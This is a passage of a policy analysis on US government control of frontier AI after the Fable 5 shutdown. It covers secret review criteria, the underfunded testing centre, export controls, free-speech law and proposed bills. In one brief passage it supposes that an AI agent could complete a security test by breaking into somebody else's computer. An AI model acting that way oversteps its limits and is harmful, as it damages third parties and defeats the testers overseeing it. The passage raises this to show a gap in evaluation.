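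Critics cite the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the company over military uses of Claude. The Brennan Center reported in June that a federal judge had concluded the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. The administration was still fighting in court in August. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and McSherry (2026) say the Pentagon wanted to punish the company.

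The judge's conclusion concerned the Pentagon's label, and it is much less clear that the June export directive was also a punishment. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests it was. Anthropic received a binding order, while OpenAI received a request two weeks later. But Fable 5 was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not, which could explain the difference. Officials also had a real report from Amazon, restricted Anthropic's main rival too, and lifted the controls after 18 days, all of which make punishment a less likely motive. thezvi adds that the directive cut off the NSA's access to Mythos, which would be odd if it were planned as revenge. Allies of the administration denied any link with the Pentagon dispute.

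This evidence fits a hasty security decision at least as well as it fits retaliation. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell the two apart, because outsiders could have checked whether officials applied the same rule to both companies.

Officials' financial interests are a related worry. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions in a case of suspected chip smuggling, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The department says it followed proper procedure, and the investigation alone doesn't show that the holdings influenced him. The case concerns chips, but the same department can decide who uses Mythos 5.

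### An advantage for firms that know the rules

In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, because the White House generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its briefings. A company that learns what officials will ask for only after finishing its model may lose weeks preparing logs and secure computers that a briefed rival could have prepared in advance.

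The size of the advantage depends on who has to use the framework. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan exempts open models. A small company that publishes its weights may therefore avoid a delay that OpenAI has to accept. The secrecy hurts a small developer of closed models more, especially one close to the threshold, because the developer cannot tell whether its model qualifies. Customers may also prefer a competitor that can say it completed the government's review.

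Secrecy about the review may hurt the government too. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The review would then miss the developers that the NSA knows least well.

### Whether the government can test the models

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. If we assume each tester costs $250,000 a year, including computing, CAISSI can afford 40 testers and AISI 320.

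The centre also lacks a permanent leader. A new director lost the job within days in April, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute now also runs the centre.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but testers whose results might show that a shutdown was unnecessary should not have to answer to the people who ordered it.

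The public already has to rely on Anthropic's account of what the centre thought of Fable 5's safeguards. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. In August, Congress began asking about the silence. The centre's estimates for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 still became public in July and September.

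Ball said that a stop-work order had covered the centre for most of the Fable 5 dispute, but OpenAI said the centre tested GPT-5.6 around the same time. These accounts seem to conflict unless the order covered only part of the centre's work or had already ended.

AISI has been more open, and in July it published its comparison of open and closed models. Its position is easier because it does not decide who may use a model, and the companies whose models it tests are mostly foreign.

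The US government spends more than the $10 million on testing, because the order gives the main role to the NSA. But other agencies also have problems. CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse it leads.

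More money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the marginal-risk test, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave. A tester who checks only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way. An agent could, for example, complete a security test by breaking into somebody else's computer.

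The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's job by law and give the Commerce centre the lead on evaluation. This would move testing from an intelligence agency to one that can publish more easily. But the change would make little sense at the centre's current budget.

### Export controls, free speech and the courts

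The June directive applied export controls to a hosted model. It is uncertain whether the law allows this, because foreign users received only the model's answers. Officials could argue that a working exploit is controlled technology, so a company that lets a foreigner request one is exporting it. That argument does not apply to a Canadian nurse who uses Fable 5 to reschedule a shift. A court might uphold the government's power to restrict some uses but still find a ban on all foreign users too broad.

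A court challenge would be difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind these controls, exempts decisions under it from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably. A company can still claim that officials violated the Constitution. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. Legion, which sued over its Canadian employees' loss of access, also faces the problem that courts often dismiss a case once the disputed order has ended.

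The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission before speaking. In the 1990s an academic named Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence for his encryption program. A district court agreed that his software was speech, but the case left no binding precedent (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*).

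Lawyers disagree about how the First Amendment applies to AI. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on a model's answers. He argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a developer's choices about training and guardrails resemble an editor's. On his view, a government that stops OpenAI from serving a willing customer interferes with both the customer's right and OpenAI's editorial choices.

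Mark and Scher take a middle position. They think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights but does protect text people create with a model. They still expect courts to allow a government approval system, because it would include procedural safeguards for developers. The secret framework would be harder to defend on these grounds because it has no known appeal process or published standard. Their paper comes from a group that wants to constrain dangerous AI, and Mark (2025) presents it in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* as a starting point.

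Vagle (2026) concludes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include free speech protections, even though nobody knows whether weights are speech. thezvi warns that supporters of a constitutional right to use any model might regret winning it, because if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use advanced models, the government would probably try to stop companies from training them.

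Mark and Scher also argue that a compulsory approval system would need a new law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. A voluntary system avoids that test. Because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, it could challenge the limits in court only by first convincing a judge that officials had forced it to agree. The voluntary label therefore weakens court review, the one check that does not depend on the president or Congress.

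### What the proposed repairs would change

Most of the proposals would make developers more accountable to the government. Fewer would make the government accountable for its own decisions.

| Proposal | What officials could do | What developers would have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Halt dangerous deployments | Report safety incidents, and in the new version accept audits of work in which AI helps build AI | Under revision, and its Republican co-author has not yet backed the changes |
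| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a shutdown in certain emergencies | Be able to shut the model down | Introduced in the House with support from both parties |
| Great American AI Act | Security testing of the most capable models | Publish more information and accept independent audits | Discussion draft |
| White House Accord | Nothing new | Set internal controls and hire an outside auditor | Signed on 29 September, voluntary |

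The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act would replace the improvised use of export controls with powers that Congress wrote for AI. A developer could read the conditions in advance, and a judge could check an order against them. The Center for American Progress wants any such power to be temporary and to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The bill that Anthropic showed legislators in October goes further on one point by requiring officials to persuade a judge before they suspend a model.

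The Great American AI Act would do more for ordinary supervision. Its audits could give the public an independent account of a model's safeguards, which the public lacked in June. Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. But none of the provisions described here sets out how a hospital could get early access to a restricted model, or whom it could ask after a refusal.

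Besides hiring outside auditors, the Accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to form internal teams by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027. An auditor could catch a company that ignores its own rules, but the Accord's published milestones put no limits on officials. The Associated Press also reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the promises.

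In June, the Supreme Court made it harder for Congress to give these decisions to an independent commission. It ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the president can dismiss the leaders of agencies that make and enforce rules, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. The lawyer Ben Rossen, quoted by thezvi, concluded that Congress could not protect the heads of an AI licensing commission from dismissal.

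Ball proposes instead that elected officials decide how safe a model must be and that private auditors, supervised by the government, check whether it meets the standard. This would make it harder to punish one company quietly, because an outside auditor would have to support the technical finding. It would also create a new problem if developers chose and paid their auditors.

### After the November elections

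Supporters of government control argue that voters can remove officials who misuse it. Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their choice. Voters removed many legislators, but the president, who controls the framework, stayed in office, and nobody outside the process had read the framework.

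The new majority takes office in January. Bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Representative Lori Trahan may go ahead with the Frontier Act without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Her new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

An AI bill will normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. That looks possible, because Josh Hawley and several other Republican senators already support AI rules. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks this will be hard without another shocking incident. He sees signs of veto-proof majorities for incident reporting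 and kill switches, but not for rules strong enough to slow AI development.

Wiblin also suggests adding money for the Commerce testing centre to a bill that the president cannot easily veto, such as the annual defence bill. That could improve the tests, but the White House could still keep the results private.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. A committee could demand the framework, the reasons for the June directive and the criteria for the approved lists, and it could examine classified parts in private. By August, several senators had written to the administration with questions about the framework, and incoming Democratic chairs have promised many investigations. Some of those chairs are lobbying against a single House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers, so responsibility for questioning the administration may be divided among several committees.
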